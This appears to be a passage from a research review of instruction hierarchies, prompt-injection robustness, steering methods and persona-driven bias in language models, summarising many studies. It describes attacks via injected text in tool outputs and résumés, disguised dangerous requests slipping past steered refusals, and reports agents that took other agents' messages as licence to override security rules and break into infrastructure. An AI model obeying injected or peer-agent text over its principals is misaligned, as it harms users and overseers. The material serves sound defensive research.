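After training, the model's scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but it got worse at everyday conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66% on a private set of questions typical of paid work in ChatGPT. A score meant to reflect users' preferences in style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both declines in a table headed "No capability regressions". Learning to put higher-ranked instructions first may have caused them, but so might the narrow range of training tasks.

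Guo and colleagues also trained versions without some of the task groups. All scores in this table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Tasks used in training | Robustness | Avoiding overrefusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| No harmless look-alikes | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| No harmless look-alikes or single constraints | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

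Without the harmless look-alikes, robustness rose by 1.6 points and helpfulness fell by 16. A provider who looked only at robustness and safety would choose that version, the least helpful of the three. The version in the last row also had no look-alikes, but its helpfulness fell by only about 2 points. The single-constraint tasks, several of which involve guarding a secret, seem to encourage refusal, and the look-alikes seem to counteract it. Most of the loss therefore comes from the choice of training tasks.

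A deployer who can't retrain a model may try to get similar protection by writing a stricter system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested what this achieves in 13 models, using two measures from the psychology of perception:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means it refuses both kinds more readily.

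The average *c* was 0.302 with system prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with the refusal prompts. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on *d′*. If *d′* stays at 2.3, a typical value in the study, switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 72% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. These findings rest mainly on ten open models, because the three most advanced ones answered only 28 to 30 requests each. They suggest that a stricter prompt mostly exchanges one kind of error for another, whereas training can reduce both.

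A security score can hide omissions as well as refusals. Suppose a recruiter wants a translation of a reference letter that contains the sentence "Please call me before you decide." A model fails if it obeys the sentence or leaves it out of the translation, but most tests count only obedience as a failure. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 tasks in which obeying inserted text, processing it as content and leaving it out give different outputs. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the text, and fidelity is the share in which the model did not leave the text out.

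None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences scored high on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in data, raised Llama's security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Among Anthropic's models, security rose from 69.3% for the small Haiku to 85.2% for the large Opus, while fidelity fell from 77.3% to 67.7%.

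This is a Pareto frontier only among the systems that Hermon and colleagues tested. Letting models reason at length before answering already raised security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9 points. Until the frontier moves further, the right system depends on the job. Missing sentences hurt a translation service more than an assistant that can send payments, but one successful attack on the assistant may be far more expensive.

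The way a model learns the ranking also affects its cost. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used five ranks: platform rules, the developer's prompt, an individual user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Ordinary preference training treats all violations as equally serious. Their version demands a larger margin between the right answer and the wrong one when the two sources are further apart in rank, and when the threatened instruction ranks higher:

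$$\delta(i,j) = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

Here *i* is the rank of the source that should prevail and *j* is the rank of the source that contradicts it, counting from 0 at the top. The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when a document contradicts a platform rule, and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it contradicts the user's message. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this method enforced the ranking better than ordinary preference training and produced half as much overrefusal.

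### Whether the gains hold outside OpenAI

OpenAI tested its method on an internal model, and many of the tests were its own. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026), an independent benchmark, can at least show whether models can be highly robust without those drawbacks. It tested 32 configurations of models from several companies on 2,323 conflicts. In one part, a user challenged the system prompt, and in the other, a tool returned text meant to redirect the user's task.

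Overall compliance with the higher-ranking instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the top. On average, models upheld the system prompt against users in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's task against tool outputs in only 69.6%. The two scores correlated at 0.83, so models that followed the deployer's instructions over the user's usually also resisted instructions in tool outputs. This is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between control and robustness, although many other differences between the models could explain it. There were exceptions, such as xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool outputs. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored only 5.4% against tool outputs, consistent with the vulnerability that *Self-Study Reconsidered* found in that family.

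Refusal does not explain the good scores. McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 replies that had resisted a tool output and found that 79% also completed the user's task fully and another 17% substantially. In control tests without conflict, average success was above 96% in both parts.

They also varied the system prompt. Adding a warning against attempts to override it raised average compliance in direct conflicts with users from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool outputs raised compliance in the other part from 63.4% to 76.2%, though the gain varied widely by model. Compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20, but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. By Gupta and Tanwisuth's reasoning, such gains could come partly from models refusing more readily, so deployers should also test harmless requests.

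Scores like these do not show why a model fails. Kariyappa and Suh separated three causes using the reasoning that some models write before answering. A model may overlook an instruction, notice both instructions but rank them wrongly, or reach the right decision but not carry it out. In one example of the third, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

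They also placed up to eight harmless exchanges between the conflicting instructions, which generally led to more violations. On tasks with rules about format, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together, but mostly overlooked the system instruction when it was far back. In a separate test, Google's Gemma 4 31B had to answer only in English although the user asked for French. It followed the English-only instruction in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. The employer with forty résumés in one session has reason to worry, because a test on the first résumé would not reveal violations that appear later in the session.

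Models can detect violations that they still commit, so a separate check can help. Kariyappa and Suh tried two checks. The better one reduced violations by 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 under fixed attacks, but by only 45% when the attacks adapted to the check.

Models may not respond to rank at all. A system prompt usually comes first and reads like a policy, so a model might obey it because of its position or wording. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model. They scored 1.89 million replies from 14 open models. Their main figures count only replies that followed one of the instructions. When an operator's instruction came first in the system message and conflicted with later messages, Qwen3 models followed it 6% to 17% of the time, and the newer Qwen3.5 models 12% to 42%.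 OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respect the ranking, and the smaller gpt-oss model followed the operator's instruction 63% of the time and the larger one 76%.

The contrast supports the view that training can teach a model which instructions outrank others, but gpt-oss also differs from Qwen in its chat format. Even gpt-oss was influenced by position, following the first of two conflicting lines in the same message about three-quarters of the time. When the task was to use a tool or write a file, every model followed the operator's line less often in the real system message than in a user message that merely labelled it as the operator's. This may be partly because the system message also contains the tool descriptions, close to the operator's line.

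Labels can matter more than roles in other settings too. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 6.8% of one set of simple conflicts with a user. When both instructions were in the user's message, the model followed the one that claimed higher authority in 42.1% of cases. Editing the model's internal numerical values made it follow the system prompt much more often.

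Gaps in the training examples may explain some of these failures. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that every conflict in *IH-Challenge* involves a constraint, such as a required format, rather than two competing tasks. They created 9,544 examples with competing tasks. In one, the system message instructs the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. The correct response puts the user's message inside the tags without following the instruction in it.

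Training on these artificial examples improved performance on four hierarchy benchmarks with more realistic conflicts. Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without it, so a model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without one gets 75%. This figure rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. On tasks without conflicts, average performance rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma. In a few cases the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that they had become too defensive. Nobody has tested them against attackers who adapt to the training.

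Such failures have already caused damage outside a test environment. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system prompts.

### Whose control grows

OpenAI illustrates the hierarchy with a mathematics tutor. The developer has told the tutor to help without giving away the answer, and a student asks for just the answer. A model that follows the hierarchy starts factoring the equation with the student instead. The student is not hostile, but the training that protects the tutor from attackers also prevents the student from choosing to get just the answer.

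The gains that Guo and colleagues report follow the same pattern. The share of conflicts with users that the model resolved in the developer's favour rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and the share it resolved in favour of OpenAI's system messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95. In conflicts between OpenAI and developers, the share resolved in OpenAI's favour stayed at 0.86. Control thus shifted from users to those who write the standing instructions. Users may not notice the loss. Laddha and colleagues searched models' replies to pairs of conflicting instructions for phrases that mentioned the conflict or hedged, and found them in at most 2.92% of any model's replies.

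None of these experiments tested fairness between groups or between viewpoints. If an employer's scoring rules are fair, an assistant that follows them despite hidden text in an application protects the applicants who didn't cheat. But if the rules favour younger applicants, a recruiter who asks the assistant to disregard age will find it harder to overrule her employer, unless the provider's own rules forbid the discrimination.

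## Control that does not pass through the prompt text

Even a model that has learned an instruction hierarchy receives trusted and untrusted text through one channel. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes this formally. A single function converts every word of the prompt into numbers, so "approve" starts out as the same numbers whether the employer or an applicant wrote it. If controllable models are vulnerable to hostile text because of this shared channel, a model steered through a separate channel should be harder to subvert.

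### A separate channel for steering

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with Mancelle-3B, a language model of 3 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. Its encoder reads a list of features that the next passage should or should not have, such as medical vocabulary or a cheerful tone. Its decoder produces text piece by piece, like any other language model, and draws on the encoder at every layer. No information passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so the text cannot overwrite the encoder's contents.

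A simplified example shows why this should help. Suppose a model has learned from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to guess from the text so far which source it is continuing. If it puts the chance of Reddit at *r*, the probability it gives to a word *w* is a weighted average:

$$P(w) = r\,P_{\text{Reddit}}(w) + (1-r)\,P_{\text{Wikipedia}}(w)$$

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.10 on Reddit and 0.01 on Wikipedia. If the text so far suggests a 20% chance that the source is Reddit, the word's probability is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. Inserting a few Reddit-like sentences might raise that chance to 90%, and the word's probability to 0.091. If the encoder supplies "Wikipedia" as the source, the probability is 0.01 with or without those sentences. In a real model, the earlier text also affects how likely the word is within each source, so supplying the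 source separately weakens the text's influence but does not remove it.

A model could still learn to ignore the encoder. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues took the features for each passage from the passage itself, so that during training the encoder always held information that the earlier text lacked. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal states into many components that people can often interpret, and grouped 7,208 of them into 844 units. They also cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and shuffled the continuations. After such a cut, the earlier text helps little in predicting what comes next, so the model has to rely on the encoder.

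In normal use, the model predicts the features of its own next passage and feeds them to the encoder. To steer it, a person shifts those features towards a target, which the system calculates from example texts or a one-sentence description. Hostile text could still influence the model indirectly by affecting the features it predicts. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals.

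### How much steering survives an attack

The tests required models to work a concept, such as terms for connections in electrical circuits, into their answers to unrelated requests. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, graded from 0 to 2 how strongly each answer expressed the concept. An automated attacker that saw only the answers then added text to the requests to suppress the concept. These are the average scores over 50 concepts.

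| Model and method of steering | Before the attack | After the attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Pythia 2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Pythia 2.8B, prompt, after training on steered conversations | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |

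The last column can mislead, as the first Pythia row shows. Castillo and colleagues warn that a percentage like this favors methods that had little to lose. Models score a little under 0.3 even without steering, so the prompt had added only about 0.17 to Pythia's score, and the attack removed roughly two-thirds of that. Subtracting the unsteered score also makes the other prompted models look worse. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 ended at about the level of unsteered models, while Mancelle-3B, steered from examples, kept about nine-tenths of what steering had added.

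The second Pythia model is a stronger competitor to Mancelle-3B. It was trained on the same steered conversations, but with the concept written in its prompt, and it still had the highest score in the table after the attack. Mancelle-3B did better under stronger attacks. An attacker that improved through training suppressed 21 of the 47 concepts that the Pythia model had expressed fluently, compared with 2 of 37 and 1 of 33 for Mancelle-3B's two methods. When the attacker could optimise the added input numerically instead of writing words, the Pythia model kept 33% of its score and Mancelle-3B kept 81%. Training a model to follow steering prompts evidently gives it considerable resistance to attack, but less resistance to strong attacks than a separate channel provides.

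The comparison with Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 is less fair to prompting. Castillo and colleagues put the steering instruction in the user's turn, where the attacker's text also appeared. Nothing marked either as more authoritative, and a model that follows an instruction in the user's turn to drop a concept is arguably behaving correctly. Putting the steering instruction in a system prompt, combined with training like that of Guo and colleagues, might have preserved more of the steering.

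A cleaner test of cause compared a smaller Mancelle, with 412 million parameters, to an ordinary model with 399 million that was trained on the same source documents. After the various attacks on the input, the small Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary model never scored above 0.83. This supports the idea that the shared channel is a cause of the weakness. But the ordinary model had no access to the features during its initial training, so part of the gap may come from learning with the features rather than from keeping them apart from the text.

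### The price and reach of the separate channel

Mancelle-3B writes less fluently than its rivals. When steered from examples, it scored 0.97 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 1.57 for prompted Qwen2.5 and 1.45 for SmolLM3. It also scored 35% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the other two scored 57% and 58%. Most of this difference probably has little to do with the control channel, since those models were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and Mancelle-3B on about 500 billion. Pythia, whose training run was closer in size, scored 39%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training on the same documents nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid this repetition would add about half as much computation as the initial training required. No one has yet shown that the method works in a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

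This method is also limited in what it can specify. An employer could use the 844 units to make the résumé assistant sound more formal, but could hardly use them to require a score from 0 to 100 with two sentences of reasons. Those instructions would still have to go in the prompt, alongside the résumés.

*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) comes closer to what the employer needs. It gives the whole system prompt an additional route into an existing model without changing the model's original parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the method did better than a matched control on two tests of instruction following and one test of resistance to misuse. But the evidence is limited, and the benefit depended heavily on which layers received the additional route.

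Separation also protects only against attacks through text. When Castillo and colleagues let an attacker write numbers directly into 14 of Mancelle-3B's layers, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Editing internal states at a single layer weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as it did the other methods. This kind of access, which also makes activation steering possible, lets an attacker bypass the channel.

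### Steering by addition

As a model processes text, each layer represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Activation steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector, to one of these:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the internal state, *v* is the vector and *α* is the strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) found *v* by a common method. They recorded the internal states for texts that show a quality and for matching texts that show its opposite, then subtracted the average of the second set from the average of the first. If a state had only two numbers, and cheerful texts averaged (3, 1) and gloomy ones (1, 2), *v* would be (2, −1). With a strength of 0.5, a state of (2, 2) would become (3, 1.5).

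Prompts also change internal states, which is why *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of activation steering. The shift a prompt causes varies from word to word, while the usual steering methods add the same vector at every word. Varying the vector's strength in a similar way worked better than the usual methods and compared well with prompting on simple concepts and personas. Prompting still worked better on complex instructions, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that activation steering did poorly when a response had to include exact words.

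In summaries written by 13 models, Braun and colleagues found that vectors gave stronger control than prompts in small models and about equal control in large ones. Prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Strong vectors first made the models invent facts that fit the requested property, and at higher strengths the summaries became repetitive. A prompt combined with a moderate vector worked best. Gemma 3 12B, for example, needed a vector strength of about 1.5 to shift a summary's sentiment by a given amount, but only 0.5 when the prompt also asked for that shift.

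None of those summaries was tested against hostile text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both answer quality and resistance to such text in three models steered to include concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge in their answers. It compared steering prompts with two kinds of vectors, those that act throughout the prompt and the answer and those that act on only four pieces of the prompt. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97% of a set of school mathematics problems without steering, 93% with a steering prompt, 78% to 79% with the four-piece vectors, and less than 7% with the vectors that acted throughout.

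The order nearly reversed when requests included hostile text demanding that the concept be left out. Prompting was then the weakest method, and the most resistant vectors were among those that acted throughout. Reducing their strength did not remove the trade-off. A vector that overrides a hostile sentence seems to override the arithmetic problem as well, so some of its robustness may come from weakening the effect of the whole prompt. The four-piece vectors offered a better balance, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors did not resolve the conflict either. The conflict may not be universal, since Mancelle-3B's quality score fell only from 1.33 to 1.19 when Castillo and colleagues raised the strength from zero to the maximum.

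### Weaker resistance to misuse

Besides holding on to a concept under attack, a robust steered model should keep refusing dangerous requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods to reduce overrefusal in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To preserve justified refusals, they included dangerous requests paired with refusals in the examples used to build the steering vectors.

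On the usual checks, most methods made the models answer more of the harmless requests they had wrongly refused, with little loss of general ability, and the models still refused most openly dangerous requests. But when attackers disguised the dangerous requests, the methods lowered the share of safe responses in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 55% to 25%. The same method lowered its share of safe responses to undisguised dangerous requests only from 97% to 87%.

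Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B. Disguised dangerous requests produced states close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests also made it more likely to answer the disguised ones. They found a similar weakness when they steered models to rely more on information in the prompt. The models made better use of relevant passages, but irrelevant ones also misled them more often.

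Steering can also increase resistance. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), vectors counteracted malicious system prompts and restored traits such as honesty to nearly normal levels, while the models remained coherent and capable. The main drawback was more repetition in long conversations. Whether a vector helps or harms robustness therefore depends on the behaviour it promotes, and Goyal and Daumé's vectors were meant to make models more willing to answer.

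### Side effects on bias and political views

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects more widely. They steered three small models to refuse less, invent fewer facts or show less bias, and measured what else changed on 18 datasets. Reasoning hardly suffered, with average changes below 2%. Social behaviour, such as not simply agreeing with the user, was the most fragile. It changed by about 5% on average in two models and by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, and in the worst case it deteriorated by 76%.

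Some side effects concerned fairness. Vectors that suppressed refusals made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups, but had almost no such effect on Qwen2.5 7B. Vectors meant to reduce invented facts changed how often models agreed with left-leaning opinions over right-leaning ones. Gemma 2 2B moved to the left and Llama 3.1 8B to the right, and shifts across the models ranged from 28% toward the left to 25% toward the right. A developer trying only to improve accuracy could therefore change which political views a product favours, and could not predict the direction from tests on another model.

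Steering directly against bias closed less than a fifth of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, so a model that avoided stereotypes in 80% of its answers would still have avoided them in less than 84%. The models already scored well, so only the harder cases may have been left. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies a vector only when the prompt resembles the cases it is meant for. This reduced side effects when the aim was to suppress refusals, but it worked poorly for bias because questions about groups look too much like ordinary requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, a conditional vector that reduced stereotyping could also increase agreement with openly toxic statements.

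Vectors for a narrower fairness problem have done better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined models that continue text in this dialect as if it should have been standard American English. Activation steering reduced the bias more than prompting did, on every measure and in all six models, but the steered models still chose the dialect continuation in only 50% to 66% of cases. Vectors can also weaken the influence of an attribute such as gender on a model's predictions. However, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that this reduces accuracy, so developers have to test how strong the correction should be.

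Siu and colleagues compared steering methods with one another but not with prompts, so their results do not show whether vectors cause more side effects than instructions would. Side effects did occur when no steering text entered the prompt, so the shared channel cannot be their only cause. One possible explanation, which Siu and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis, is that models store many concepts in overlapping internal states, so steering one also changes others.

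It thus seems that hostile text is mainly a problem for prompting, while steering of any kind can cause unwanted changes in other behaviour. An employer who could use a separate channel to tell the résumé assistant to disregard age would have less reason to worry about a line hidden in an applicant's résumé. The employer would still have to check whether the instruction had changed the scores of women or of applicants with foreign names.

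## What happens to groups when the prompt sets a persona or an audience

A system prompt rarely describes only the task. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, from ChatGPT's and Claude's to those of small user-built chatbots, in which over 90% gave the model a role or an identity. The employer with the résumé assistant might begin with a persona prompt, such as "You are a blunt, experienced recruiter", and then describe the audience with "You are talking to a manager who is a practising Christian". Neither sentence mentions the applicants or asks for unequal treatment, so any change in how the assistant treats a group would be a side effect.

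### Personas in earlier models

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas, including 69 historical figures, to the model behind ChatGPT and collected over half a million outputs. In the main tests, they asked for something bad about a group, a country or a profession. A program scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1, and they kept the highest score from several attempts. These scores averaged 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.64 for "a terrible person". When they asked outright for toxic statements, the model complied 13% of the time by default and 94% of the time as the terrible person.

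A model that plays a terrible person convincingly is arguably doing what the prompt asks, so those figures reflect controllability as much as fairness. The differences between targets are more relevant to equal treatment. Averaged over all personas, toxicity towards racial groups ranged from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans. This reverses the usual pattern of abuse online, and Deshpande and colleagues suspect that human feedback in training had protected some groups more than others. Neutral requests were safer, but more than 8% of answers still scored above 0.5 when the prompt was only "Say something about" a target.

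A persona can lead a model to treat groups unequally even when it produces no insults. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas defined by disability, religion, race, gender or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. On average, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied one. Yet when they asked directly, the model's answer was that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

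When the model was given the persona of a disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals that cited the disability. Some of the harm was harder to notice because the model did answer. On a college mathematics test, it did 39% worse as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, counting only the questions it answered as both. In this version of GPT-3.5, 80% of personas had a significant drop on at least one test, compared with 100% in the version released that November and 42% in the stronger GPT-4 Turbo.

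The wording of the persona prompts probably contributed. One of the three that Gupta and colleagues used instructed the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess what a disabled person knows. Adding a relevant occupation, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the difference considerably, while general instructions against stereotyping had little effect. The model seems to have used a stereotype to infer what the prompt left out about the persona, and to have relied on it less when the prompt supplied that information.

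Choosing a persona from the affected group is not a reliable remedy. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested personas on tasks including labelling hate speech. The persona that best reproduced a group's judgements did not always share that group's demographics, and every model tested showed bias whatever the prompt.

### Kinder personas

If a hostile persona makes a model's output worse, a kind one might improve it. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with HEXACO, a psychological model of six personality traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. They prompted GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to be high or low in one trait at a time.

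High agreeableness more than halved the models' average toxicity when they continued provocative texts. On a scale of 0 to 100, it fell from 13.2 to 6.4 for GPT-4o mini, from 21.2 to 9.1 for Llama and from 26.1 to 10.6 for Qwen.

To measure stereotyping, Wang and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. The bias score is

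$$S = (1-A)\left(\frac{2B}{E}-1\right)$$

where *A* is the share of right answers, *E* is the number of wrong ones and *B* is the number of wrong ones that fit the stereotype. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, with seven errors that fit the stereotype and three that go against it, the score is 0.10 × (14/10 − 1) = 0.04, or 4%. This equals the seven stereotyped answers minus the three opposite ones, divided by 100. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a model makes few errors or that its errors cancel out.

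A persona with high agreeableness lowered GPT-4o mini's average bias score on BBQ from 1.55% to 0.54%, while one with low agreeableness raised it to 3.39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a suitable personality could be an easy way to reduce bias and toxicity, but they warn against judging a persona by its tone. When GPT-4o mini wrote about people from various groups, 34.5% of its texts were clearly positive by default and 53.5% with high agreeableness. The share was highest, at 92.0%, with low honesty-humility, because that persona flattered everyone. But it also made the model's answers more stereotyped, raising its BBQ score from 1.55% to 2.49%.

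### The gap between groups

A model's tone can improve without its treatment of groups becoming more equal. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, therefore measure the difference between groups separately from the overall level. Their between-group gap is the average difference over all pairs of groups:

$$G = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\mu_i-\mu_j\right|$$

*K* is the number of groups, and *μ*ᵢ is the average sentiment of the texts about group *i*, on a scale from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive. The fraction in front of the sum divides it by the number of pairs.

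Suppose a model's texts about three groups have average sentiments of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The differences between pairs of groups are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the gap, which is their mean, is 0.40 / 3 = 0.133. If a cheerful persona raises every average by 0.20, the averages become 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the gap is still 0.133 because the differences haven't changed. If the persona instead raised only the lowest average, from 0.30 to 0.40, the gap would fall to 0.067.

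As with viewpoints, each group's level matters as well as the differences between groups, because lowering all three groups to 0.30 would also close the gap. A gap of zero is not always the right target, since an accurate text about one political movement may have to describe more violence than an accurate text about another.

### Three depths of measurement

Feng and colleagues used the same six traits, each high or low, with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They first checked the prompts with a 100-item personality questionnaire, and all three models' scores generally moved in the requested direction. But the models only partly reproduced the way traits vary together in people. The correlation between a model's pattern and the human one was 0.43 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for Llama, compared with 0.56 between groups of people. Prompts for a high level of one trait changed the other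 traits in ways that hardly resembled human personality. Wang and colleagues point out that agreeable people tend to be less prejudiced, which is one reason to expect kind personas to be fair. Feng and colleagues' results weaken that reason, because a model that imitates agreeableness need not also become less prejudiced.

Feng and colleagues then measured bias in multiple-choice questions, open text and word associations, which they regard as successively deeper levels of bias. On the BBQ multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini had no measured bias on gender, race or sexual orientation by default, but its bias scores were 70.0% on physical appearance and 46.7% on social class. None of the twelve personas consistently reduced bias scores, and several raised them. The highest average score was 54.5%, for Llama with low honesty-humility, which reached 100% on both physical appearance and class.

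For open text, the models continued sentences about people or beliefs in four areas: gender, race, politics and religion. A program scored the sentiment, and Feng and colleagues compared the gap between groups under each persona with the default gap. Of the 144 comparisons (12 personas, four areas and three models), only a small minority showed a change clearly different from zero. The clearest changes were in GPT-4o mini.

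| Persona given to GPT-4o mini | Gap between racial groups | Gap between religions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| High agreeableness | 0.037 | 0.096 |
| High honesty-humility | 0.050 | 0.158 |
| High emotionality | 0.075 | 0.180 |
| Low openness | 0.056 | 0.153 |

High agreeableness removed about three-quarters of the racial gap and widened the religious gap only slightly, which is close to what a deployer would hope for. The other personas also narrowed the racial gap but roughly doubled the religious one. In Llama, low agreeableness raised the gap between texts about men and women from 0.064 to 0.363, while DeepSeek hardly changed.

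These results are less certain than the study's title suggests. With 144 comparisons at the usual 95% level, about seven would appear significant by chance. The samples were also small, with 50 texts per gender in each condition. GPT-4o mini's default gender gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.30, so a persona could have halved it without the study detecting the change. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the sentiment of a subset of the texts. Its ratings matched the program's on the direction of 75.7% of the changes in overall tone, but only 54.2% of the changes in gaps, close to the 50% expected by chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that personas do not reliably reduce the gaps than for the claim that they redistribute bias from one group to another.

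In the third test, the model assigned words such as "innocent" and "criminal" to one of two identities, such as "white" or "black". A model that gives all the favourable words to the favoured group and all the unfavourable ones to the other scores 1, and random assignment scores about 0. The three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93 by default. Personas changed almost nothing, although the largest single shift was 0.43 towards zero.

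Feng and colleagues conclude that persona prompts affect what a model expresses more than what it associates. The pattern in the results fits this conclusion, but the word-association task also measures what a model writes in response to a prompt. Unlike ordinary use, the task forces the model to choose between two identities, and each score comes from a single run. A model that associates words in this way might still write fairly when it has other options. Testing whether a persona changes the associations inside a model would require examining the model's internal states.

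### How Wang and Feng can both be right

The papers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues calculate a trait's overall effect by subtracting the result for its low version from the result for its high version. By this measure, agreeableness appears to lower Llama 3.1 70B's average BBQ score by 4.87 points, from 6.41% to 1.54%. But the default score was 1.50%, so the agreeable persona did not improve the score, and the whole effect came from the disagreeable persona making the model worse. Feng and colleagues compare every persona with the default, which is also the comparison a deployer needs when deciding whether to add one.

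In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini was less biased with high agreeableness than by default, but the improvement was smaller than it looks from the average scores. Those scores cover eleven categories, and the model leans against the stereotype in some of them, which cancels out part of the bias in the others. If the signs are ignored, GPT-4o mini's average distance from zero falls from 2.90 to 2.18 points, a drop of a quarter, compared with two-thirds when the signs are kept. Llama's average distance barely changes, from 3.77 to 3.74.

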